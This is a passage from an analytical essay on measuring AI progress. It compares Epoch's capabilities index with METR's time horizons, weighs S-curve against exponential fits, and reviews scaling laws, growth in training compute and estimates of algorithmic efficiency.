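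The two scores come from different problem sets. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 to 43 problems. Wrong answer keys lower scores, so the corrections may explain a little of the rise. But even if half of the early correct answers had been marked wrong, the first score would still have been only about 10%.

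The percentage of problems a model solves has to flatten as it nears 100%, however fast the model improves. This would happen even if the model started at 5% and its odds of solving a problem (its successes divided by its failures) kept doubling.

| Doublings of the odds | Score | Gain since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | – |
| 2 | 17% | 12 points |
| 4 | 46% | 28 points |
| 6 | 77% | 31 points |
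| 8 | 93% | 16 points |
| 10 | 98% | 5 points |

In odds, the rise from 5% to 97.6% is 9.6 doublings, or one every six weeks, although the last three rows alone would suggest that progress was running out. But odds are a poor unit when scores are nearly perfect. On 43 problems, a model that misses one has odds of 42 to 1, about twice those of a model that misses two, so one lucky guess can look like a doubling.

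Researchers replace each saturated test with a harder one, so the new scores don't continue the old series. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes this problem and warns against misreading the scores. By 2018, language models were beating people on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks into one scale. Its formula for a model's score on a benchmark is

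score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is a slope, which is higher for tests that separate models more sharply. This is an item-response model of the same family as the Rasch model, with a slope added for each benchmark. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 130 scores 27%, one with 140 scores 50% and one with 150 scores 73%.

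Epoch fits all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together to find the values that best reproduce the known scores. Most models have scores on only a minority of the tests, but Epoch can still place them on a common scale because shared tests link them, either directly or through other models.

On this index, OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 125.8 points, GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) scores 167. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. A later estimate gives 14 points a year since September 2024, and the rise from GPT-5 to Astra equals about 16 points a year. The best score has therefore risen at a nearly constant rate since it sped up in 2024.

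Epoch AI looked for the same bend in other data and found it in the logarithms of METR's time horizons and in a combined index of mathematics tests, but not in WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark. The matching results may not be fully independent, because around 2024 developers began training models to reason step by step, and test makers released many new mathematics, coding and reasoning tests that suited those models well.

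The index has no true zero, so GPT-5's score being 19% higher than GPT-4's does not mean that it is 19% more capable. The scale is also arbitrary, and an early version gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7. Differences between scores are more meaningful than ratios, but they depend on the logistic formula, which assumes that going from 27% to 50% on a test takes as much extra ability as going from 50% to 73%. Another S-shaped formula could fit the scores about as well and space the models differently.

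### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by timing people as they complete it, which gives a scale with a true zero. Most of the tasks are in software engineering. The shortest take a person a few seconds, and the longest in the original set included machine-learning projects meant to take an expert about eight hours.

For each model, METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. With t for the human time, h for the horizon and β for a slope, the formula is

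odds of success = (h/t)^β

At t = h the odds are 1 to 1, a 50% chance. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of one hour has odds of 2 to 1 on a half-hour task and 1 to 2 on a two-hour task.

A horizon of twelve hours does not mean that the model works for twelve hours, or that it can replace a person for that long. It may finish in minutes, and it fails half the time. For 80% reliability the odds must be 4, so the horizon shrinks to

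h₈₀ = h / 4^(1/β)

which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1, and a tenth when β is 0.6. Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They put the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, at 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at 15. The two horizons had grown at about the same rate. If β stayed at 1 all the way, 99% reliability would cut a twelve-hour horizon to about seven minutes.

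### How a straight line and an exponential can agree

Both formulas give the odds of success, so we can set them side by side:

Epoch: odds = e^(a(C − D))

METR: odds = e^(β(ln h − ln t))

The logarithm of the horizon, ln h, has the same role in METR's formula as ability, C, has in Epoch's. If ability rises by g each year, then ln h = ln h₀ + g × years, and

h = h₀e^(g × years)

When the ability that Epoch reports rises at a steady rate, the time horizon that METR reports grows exponentially, because the horizon is e raised to the power of ability.

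Despite this algebra, the two records may not match, because the tests differ. They match only if each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for models by about the same amount, anywhere on the scale. This can be checked in the table's last column, which shows each gain in index points divided by the number of times the horizon doubled. The horizon for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, comes from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

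| Model | Release | ECI | 50% time horizon | Points per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 40 minutes | 4.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3.6 hours | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 156 | About 12 hours | About 3 |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the index rose by about 30 points and the horizon doubled 7.7 times, so a doubling corresponds to roughly 4 points. In March 2026, METR made a correction that cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are from before the correction, and the one for Opus 4.6 is from after it. A 20% error is only a third of a doubling, so it hardly affects the comparison.

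If 4 index points correspond to one doubling of the horizon, a gain of 14 to 16 points a year implies that the horizon doubles about every three months. METR's fit since 2024 gives almost the same figure. The linear growth of the index and the exponential growth of the horizon therefore describe the same progress, so neither is evidence against the other.

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider what would happen if the computing available to AI, adjusted for better algorithms, kept growing exponentially. They conclude that capabilities might grow linearly, exponentially or anywhere in between. The range is this wide partly because of ignorance about AI and partly because the growth rate depends on the unit used to measure capability.

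### How fast the horizon doubles

The doubling time in METR's record depends on the starting date, so the record is not a perfect exponential. The table gives METR's fits from January 2026 for three starting years, followed by later estimates from the UK AI Security Institute (for the 80% horizon), the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and Anthropic.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
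|---|---|---|
| METR, models since 2019 | About 200 days | 3.5-fold |
| METR, models since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| METR, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| UK AI Security Institute, May 2026 | 4.2 months | 7-fold |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | 4 to 4.5 months | 6- to 8-fold |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | About 4 months | 8-fold |

Growth has clearly sped up since 2019, but the present rate is uncertain. Two years of growth would produce a 300-fold increase if the doubling time is 89 days, but a 64-fold increase if it is four months.

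The choice of tasks affects these rates. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set that January, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The models had not changed, but the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 grew by 1.3 to 1.9 doublings.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through this easier range between GPT-4 and o1, so some of the growth in those years may reflect the tasks. If so, the index should have gained fewer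 points per doubling of the horizon in that period than later, but it gained more. The two sets of tests may differ too much for this comparison to settle the matter.

The human times are also uncertain, because METR has only a few timings for some tasks and has to guess the times for others. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included this uncertainty in the calculation. A plausible systematic error in the timings could raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is expected, since multiplying all the horizons by the same number doesn't change their growth rate. An error that grew with difficulty would be more serious. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people, those tasks would take an ordinary expert longer than recorded, and the true growth would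 be faster than the published figure.

### Where the measurements give out

METR can measure a model's time horizon accurately only if it has tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for its estimated twelve-hour horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. Lee reports that David Rein of METR urged readers to take the organization's warnings about extreme noise literally.

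Later models were even harder to measure. In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that its test tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. In June it published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but did not consider them robust. From spring 2026, METR's chart could no longer show whether growth was continuing at the same rate, speeding up or slowing down.

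METR released a new version in November, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which follows an account in MIT Technology Review, says the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. However, the times for the longest tasks are estimates, so the evidence for the new part of the scale is weaker than for the old part.

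### The case for an S-curve

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that a curve that levels off fits METR's data at least as well as an exponential does. METR had considered a logistic curve and put its inflection point far in the future. Ge et al. fitted a logistic curve to the 15 leading models in METR's data and got an inflection point of 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared.

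The difference comes largely from how they measure error. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues fit the horizon itself, so a 5-minute error counts equally for every model. Five minutes is 3% of the horizon of the newest model in their data, but more than GPT-4's entire horizon. The last few models therefore determine the shape of their curve. Its typical error is about 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair because METR did not choose its curve to minimize that error.

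They also offer an explanation. In their second model, a horizon is the product of two components:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" covers what a model gains from its initial training on large amounts of data, and "reasoning" covers what it gains from further training to work through problems step by step. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Both components follow S-curves over time, and the reasoning component counts only for models that reason. The fit puts the inflection point for base ability at 21 November 2024, shortly after the first reasoning model came out, and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. In this model, reasoning kept the horizon growing as gains from initial training slowed, and the horizon will level off without another breakthrough. Ge and colleagues say they aim to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and they do not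 claim to have shown that the horizon will level off.

They also tried exponential components, which fitted far worse than the S-curves, with a typical error of about 54 minutes against 14. The poor fit must be at least partly due to how they estimated the exponential version, because if γ₂ is zero it reduces to an ordinary exponential like METR's, whose error is only 18 minutes. The result is therefore weaker evidence against exponential components than it looks.

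Their mathematical proof is limited in a different way because it does not account for the speed-up in METR's horizons around 2024. It shows that a product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially, then more slowly, then levels off. The percentage growth rate of a single logistic curve only ever falls, and multiplying curves adds their percentage growth rates, so the product can only slow down. The fitted model can speed up because reasoning enters it late, a case the proof does not cover.

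### What later models did to the forecast

The simple S-curve implies a testable ceiling on the horizon. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The newest model in the data, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, came out five months after that point, and METR put its horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes. If the curve passes near that value, its ceiling must be below about 5 hours 24 minutes.

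Claude Opus 4.5, from the same month, nearly reached that limit, at 5 hours 20 minutes in METR's January table. The paper, dated 9 February, does not include this result. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, and Mythos Preview 16 or more. Some of this increase comes from the new task set, which raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%. Raising the limit by the same proportion brings it to 8.4 hours. The wide interval for Opus 4.6 includes 8.4 hours, but the result for Mythos Preview is about twice that.

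The two-component version stayed accurate for only slightly longer. Its forecast stays close to METR's long-run exponential until July 2026. Doubling every seven months from 2 hours 42 minutes gives about five and a half hours by then, or perhaps nine on the new tasks, and Mythos Preview had passed both figures by the spring. The long-run exponential was therefore also too low, so the S-curve's failure does not support the seven-month doubling time. Cotra (2026) describes a similar underestimate in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January she expected the best horizon at the end of the year to be around 24 hours. By March, Opus 4.6 had already reached about half that, and she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

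In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander uses the paper as his main example of people announcing the end of an exponential too early. He also mentions official forecasts of solar power, which repeatedly predicted a levelling-off that did not come. For a trend that nobody understands, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If the rapid growth has lasted T years, one version of the rule gives the chance that it will last at least another x as

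T / (T + x)

With T = 7 and x = 2 this is 78%, which leaves a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years.

Alexander is right that a process with a ceiling may still be far from it when someone fits a curve. But he chose examples in which the sceptics were wrong. Clock speeds had grown exponentially for decades by 2003, and an engineer who used Lindy's law that year to predict that they would keep doing so would have been badly wrong. An engineer who knew about leaking transistors might have avoided the mistake. Lindy's law is useful only when we know nothing about the causes of growth, and we know some of the causes for AI.

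The new data do not fit the two-component model's original numbers, but they do not rule out the idea behind it. Ge and colleagues could fit the data by moving the inflection point of reasoning to 2027 or adding a third component. That flexibility makes the idea hard to refute, but computing hardware also progressed by one method taking over from another. The conference version of the paper has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and the later measurements do not support that claim.

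In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) fitted a series of S-curves to the number of well-known AI systems and the number of AI papers. They estimated that the current wave was growing fastest around 2024 and would fade between 2035 and 2040 without a fundamental innovation. Their data end in 2023, so the estimated midpoint, where growth is fastest, lies just beyond the last observation, where a logistic fit is least reliable. A count of systems also gives GPT-2 and GPT-6 the same weight, regardless of their capability.

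### A possible second bend upwards

Newer evidence suggests that progress at Anthropic has sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have gained points on the company's own version of the capabilities index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the change to AI's help with research. It also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

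This acceleration depends on models that the public cannot use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who finds the result convincing, concedes that the released models alone could show a single jump, at Mythos, with no lasting change in pace. Epoch's public index shows no similar acceleration. It gained about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to Astra, close to its rate since 2024. "Twice as fast" is a meaningful claim on an interval scale, but one year is a short time in which to tell a lasting change in pace from a single jump.

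### What success on these tasks measures

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) take METR's seven-month doubling time to mean that AI systems become "over three times more capable each year". They project that by 2030 AI will be about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4. The arithmetic is right for METR's time horizon, which is measured in hours of human work, but capability is a different quantity. The time horizon rose 61-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5. O'Neill and colleagues also cite a framework that scores models across ten areas of human cognition, and on that framework the score roughly doubled, from 27% to 57%. GPT-5 scored well on reading, mathematics and general knowledge, and poorly on storing long-term memories.

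Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, ten weeks later, had about twelve. If hours measured ability directly, this gain of about seven hours would, oddly, be a greater advance than everything from the first computer to Opus 4.5.

The horizon also depends on which tasks are tested. By Nordhaus's figures, a person needs 80 seconds to multiply two five-digit numbers by hand, so a thousand such multiplications take 22 hours. A pocket calculator's chip in the 1970s could do them all without a mistake, so it would have had an enormous horizon on a test made up of such problems. *The latest AI scaling graph*, a 2025 post on the blog of the AI critic Gary Marcus, praises the care that went into METR's tasks but argues that human time is a flawed measure of difficulty. The objection is strong against any claim about intelligence in general but weaker within software engineering,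 where human time predicts fairly well which tasks a model will fail.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin mainly argues that even those tasks are far from real work. METR itself notes that all of them can be scored automatically, none involves working with other agents, and few punish mistakes or limit resources. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of its peers. ErnestScribbler's check shows why that criticism casts more doubt on the horizons than on their growth rate.

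Data from real work suggest that AI agents can handle much longer tasks on METR's tests than in practice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on internal research tasks that take humans two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Putting these figures into METR's formula, with the middle of each range as the task length, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon thus doubled every five months, nearly as fast as on METR's tasks, but it remained much shorter. Mythos Preview had already reached 16 hours on METR's tasks by the spring. The estimate is rough because it uses only two success rates for each month, and OpenAI's researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents.

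Reliability seems to be improving more slowly. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The same rough calculation supports his claim, putting the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, although both values are well below the length of the shortest tasks in the data. If this holds up, the agents are succeeding at longer work without becoming much more reliable on short work, and the choice between a 50% and an 80% success threshold affects the horizon's growth rate as well as its length.

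METR tested judgement more directly in its November update. Newsroom America reports that models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, but this is much harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm. The tasks that are easiest to measure are therefore also the easiest to train for, so growth on them probably overstates growth elsewhere.

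Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, much as people do on mental tests. This correlation is the case for a single general ability, and it allows Epoch to summarize many results in one number. But people designed most of these benchmarks to tell current models apart, and the tests lean towards mathematics, coding and questions with definite answers. After a century of work, psychologists could not turn a similar correlation into a unit of human intelligence. The length of well-defined software tasks that models can complete has grown exponentially, but nobody has yet measured comparable growth in judgement.

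## How much capability more computing buys

Kurzweil has to connect computing hardware to intelligence, and researchers can measure one such connection using training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Models trained with more compute generally do better, but each doubling helps only a little. Developers have made fast progress by using about five times as much compute every year, and most of that increase does not come from cheaper hardware.

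### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They found that the loss L fell smoothly as training compute C grew:

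L = (C₀/C)^0.05

where C₀ is a constant. Doubling compute multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, which is a cut of 3.4%. Halving the loss takes 1/0.05 = 20 doublings, about a millionfold increase. At fivefold growth a year, that takes 8.6 years.

The formula must fail eventually, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers now often add a floor, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) does in its definition of a scaling law:

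L = L∞ + AC^(−α)

Only the part of the loss above the floor L∞, the reducible part, can shrink. Including the floor in the fit changes the exponent greatly. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) lists two values from one 2022 study, 0.05 without a floor and 0.154 with one. They conflict less than they seem to. Suppose the loss is 3 and the floor is 2. With an exponent of 0.154, doubling compute cuts the reducible part by 10%, from 1 to 0.9. That is about 3.4% of the whole loss, the same cut that an exponent of 0.05 gives without a floor. If compute grows fivefold a year, the reducible part would halve in 2.8 years, but the whole loss could never halve. As with test scores, the percentage depends on where the scale's zero is.

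The exponent may also shrink at larger scales. *Logarithmic-time Schedules* fits its experiments with an exponent of about 0.115 for small amounts of compute and 0.032 for large ones. At 0.032, halving the loss would take about 2.5 billion times as much compute. Power laws also appear outside language. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that networks follow them almost as closely when they learn to predict random walks, which are sequences of random steps between linked points.

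It is hard to tell from a 3.4% cut in loss how much more a model can do. For a model with a loss of 2, the cut raises the typical probability of the right token by about 7%. Over a thousand tokens these gains multiply, and the probability of the whole text rises by a factor of more than 10²⁹, but neither figure measures what the model can newly do for a user.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

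The 2020 law covers only text prediction. Developers now also spend compute on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, and on longer reasoning before each answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that run-time methods, such as longer reasoning, improve a model after training ends.

Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning time made models more capable. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found that every model to set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. But the returns to compute still seem to diminish. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, its charts showed accuracy on a mathematics competition rising roughly with the logarithm of compute, both for reinforcement learning and for reasoning time.

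Training compute has also become a less complete measure of the compute needed to produce an answer. Developers train a model once, but the model uses compute to reason about every question, and developers can increase one to reduce the other. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times as much compute in training reduces the compute needed at run time by about a factor of ten.

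### Chess, weather and oil wells

Older uses of computers show a similar pattern. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of performance and computing power in five fields. They concluded that exponentially more computing had produced roughly linear gains.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing | Share of variation that computing explains | Growth in computing per year |
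|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 38% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 95% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | Error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% | 51% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 145% |
| BP's offshore exploration | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 70% |

In some of these fields, the reason is that each improvement multiplies the computation needed. If a chess player has ten possible moves each turn, looking four turns ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means checking a million. Weather forecasters who double the resolution of a model in all three dimensions need eight times as much computation.

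Some of the evidence is thin. The protein result rests on five programs. Thompson and colleagues meant to study four oil companies but kept only BP, because the data for the others were too sparse or implausible. Their BP figures also imply that drilling success should have fallen over time, because 70% annual growth in computing adds about 10 points a year to success, while they estimate that increasing difficulty subtracts 14.

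The shares in the table probably credit computing with some gains that came from better software, since software improved over the same years. Thompson and colleagues themselves cite a finding that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at Garry Kasparov's level, although IBM needed a supercomputer to beat him in the late 1990s. Thompson and colleagues argue that computing caused the gains because engineers in these fields test the effect of more computing directly. That is good evidence that more computing helps, but it doesn't separate the effect of computing from that of better software.

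Whether the growth is linear also depends on the unit here. Elo ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so a gain of 242 points multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by about four. Measured in odds, playing strength grows as the 0.6 power of computing, so when computing grows exponentially, the odds do too.

This reply is weaker for forecast errors, because degrees of error have a true zero. The error in three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. Thompson and colleagues also fitted a power law to these data, with an exponent of about 0.036, which matches them almost as well as their straight line does. The power law implies that halving the error takes about 300 million times as much computing.

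### What makes training compute grow

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Its estimate for the period since 2018 is 4.2-fold a year, driven by more chips in each training run (1.69-fold a year), longer runs (1.53-fold) and faster chips (1.41-fold).

Speed per chip is not price-performance, because faster chips may cost more. To split the growth by money instead, take the recent 49% yearly growth in computing per dollar and Epoch's estimate that runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Spending on chips must then supply the rest:

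1.49 × 1.4 × 2.4 = 5

Cheaper hardware accounts for about a quarter of the growth on a logarithmic scale. This split is rough because the estimates cover different years, but hardware clearly contributes the smaller part. The table uses the 2020 exponent to show what would happen if the other sources stopped contributing.

| What keeps growing | Training compute per year | Increase in ten years | Years to halve the loss |
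|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance, spending and length of runs | 5-fold | 10 million-fold | 8.6 |
| Price-performance and spending | 3.6-fold | 340,000-fold | 11 |
| Price-performance only | 1.49-fold | 54-fold | 35 |

Runs will probably stop lengthening soon. A developer with a fixed release date can start early and train for longer, or start later with better chips and methods. If these improve together at a continuous rate g, a run of length T produces a result proportional to

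T e^(−gT)

This is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch assumes that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and price-performance 1.35-fold, so g = ln 4.05 = 1.4 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On current trends, runs would reach that length around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. Faster progress in algorithms would make the best length shorter.

Developers could make up for this by adding chips faster, but they would need a growing share of the world's stock. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that the computing power of the hardware behind leading models grows 2.4-fold a year, about as fast as the world's stock of Nvidia chips (2.3-fold). If that hardware kept growing 2.4-fold a year and training runs stopped getting longer, halving the loss would take about 16 years.

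### Better algorithms

Algorithmic progress means that reaching a given level of performance takes less compute. If the same result takes a third as much compute each year, developers benefit as if they had three times as many chips. Researchers call the product of actual compute and algorithmic efficiency "effective compute". Genewein and colleagues estimate its yearly growth by multiplying 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, and round the result down to tenfold.

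Hardly anyone agrees on the last factor. The first two rows of the table come from studies that Tadepalli reviews, and the third comes from Ho and colleagues. The last row is an estimate from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

| What the comparison holds fixed | Improvement per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction by language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
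| Score on science questions, counting compute at run time | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Score on the capabilities index | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| A capability that another model already has ("catch-up") | – | 16 to 60 |

Over five years, a 3-fold rate compounds to about 240 and a 60-fold rate to almost 800 million.

Catch-up estimates can be high because a follower can train its model on a stronger model's answers, which researchers call distillation. The follower's compute total then leaves out the compute the leader used. Ho and colleagues therefore excluded distilled models. Prices are also misleading. The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, but Tadepalli points out that the drop partly reflects hardware, pricing and distillation.

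The range of 1 to 50 comes instead from uncertainty about how much capability extra compute adds. Ho and colleagues count any gain that compute does not explain as algorithmic progress, so their estimate depends on this figure. To measure it, they compared models of different sizes within three families from Meta, each trained with a single recipe. Two of the families imply algorithmic progress of 4-fold and 5-fold a year. In the third, extra compute added less capability, which left more of the gain to be explained by algorithms, and the estimate rose to 20-fold a year.

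A more basic problem is that an algorithm may not have one fixed efficiency. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from small models and measured how much efficiency fell. Multiplied together, the improvements' separate effects came to a 21.7-fold gain, but the improvements combined gave a gain of only 7.9-fold.

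Most of the gain the researchers could reconstruct came from two changes that help more at larger scales. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level.

The other change corrected Kaplan and colleagues' advice on how to divide additional compute between model size and data. For ten times the compute, they had recommended a model 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much data. Researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that both should increase about 3.2-fold. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. These figures depend on extrapolating from small models to far larger ones, so they are uncertain too.

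If Gundlach and colleagues are right, some apparent algorithmic progress comes from growth in compute. Even if nobody invents anything, the Transformer's efficiency relative to an LSTM rises every year that compute budgets grow, while using the Transformer itself as the baseline would show no progress. Tadepalli calculates from their work that improvements equally helpful at every scale raised efficiency by only about 9% a year.

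### Diminishing returns or proportional growth

One reading of all this is that returns to compute diminish steeply, and that rapidly rising inputs have hidden it. The other is that capability grows in proportion to effective compute once researchers measure it in a useful unit, such as the time horizon. Ho and colleagues' results make it possible to compare them on the same data. Within a family of models, their capability score rises with the logarithm of training compute:

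score = 0.168 ln C + b

where b stands for the quality of the algorithms. Ten times the compute adds 0.39 points. GPT-5 scores 1.05 points above GPT-4, so compute alone would have had to rise about 500-fold to produce that difference. This looks like the first reading.

They also found that the score predicts METR's time horizon h fairly well:

h = e^(3.69 × score − 4.58)

Substituting one formula into the other makes h proportional to C^0.62. Ten times the compute now multiplies the horizon by 4.2, and steady exponential growth in compute makes the horizon grow exponentially. This is closer to the second reading but still short of it, because strict proportion would require an exponent of 1. With an exponent of 0.62, doubling the horizon takes three times the compute.

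The exponent could be higher. Tadepalli cites estimates that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic progress adds a further 3.6-fold, so effective compute grows 16-fold. By METR's fastest estimate, the horizon grows 17-fold a year, which makes the exponent about 1. If the horizon instead doubles every four months, it grows 8-fold a year and the exponent is 0.75.

The next table applies Ho and colleagues' central figures to each source of growth.

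| Source | Growth per year | Share of the gain in score | Growth in time horizon from this source alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.49-fold | 12% | 1.3-fold |
| Longer runs | 1.4-fold | 10% | 1.2-fold |
| More spending on chips | 2.4-fold | 26% | 1.7-fold |
| Better algorithms | 6-fold | 52% | 3-fold |
| All together | 30-fold | 100% | 8-fold |

Cheaper hardware, the part of the process that Kurzweil's curve describes, accounts for about an eighth of the gain. Its share stays between 8% and 14% when the three families of models are used separately. Cheaper hardware alone would double the time horizon every 2.8 years, more slowly than price-performance doubles.

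The evidence favours the view that a further doubling of compute brings diminishing returns. Someone who buys work by the hour can reasonably measure capability by the horizon instead of the score, but most estimates of the exponent are below 1 even on that measure. On either measure, capability grows exponentially only if its inputs do too. If effective compute rose by the same amount each year instead of the same percentage, the horizon would grow only as a power of time, and the score only logarithmically.

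Progress would not stop if spending and the length of training runs stopped growing, because algorithms could keep improving. If they improved 6-fold a year and hardware kept getting cheaper, the horizon would still double about every six months. But the 6-fold rate comes from years when budgets grew quickly, and the algorithms that helped most were those that gained from larger budgets.

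## AI doing research

If AI systems can do research, the number of effective researchers can grow as fast as the computing that runs those systems. This is the best argument for expecting knowledge to grow as hardware does, and it holds even if φ is below 1, because knowledge still grows exponentially as long as research effort does. Until now, research effort had to come from people, and in the chip industry it took about ten years to double. Epoch AI estimates that the world's computing capacity for AI doubles every seven months, a figure that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

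Better algorithms would add to this because they let the same chips run more or better systems. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. At that rate, developers could in principle run ten billion times as many copies of today's systems in ten years. Even if budgets stopped growing, the computing cost of a given AI task would fall at least fourfold a year by their estimate, so a task that costs $1 billion now would cost less than $1,000 a decade later. If AI systems also improve AI, each generation could speed up the next, and growth could become faster than exponential. Genewein and colleagues think frictions would typically slow such growth into an S-curve, but they do not know when.

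### The steps left to people

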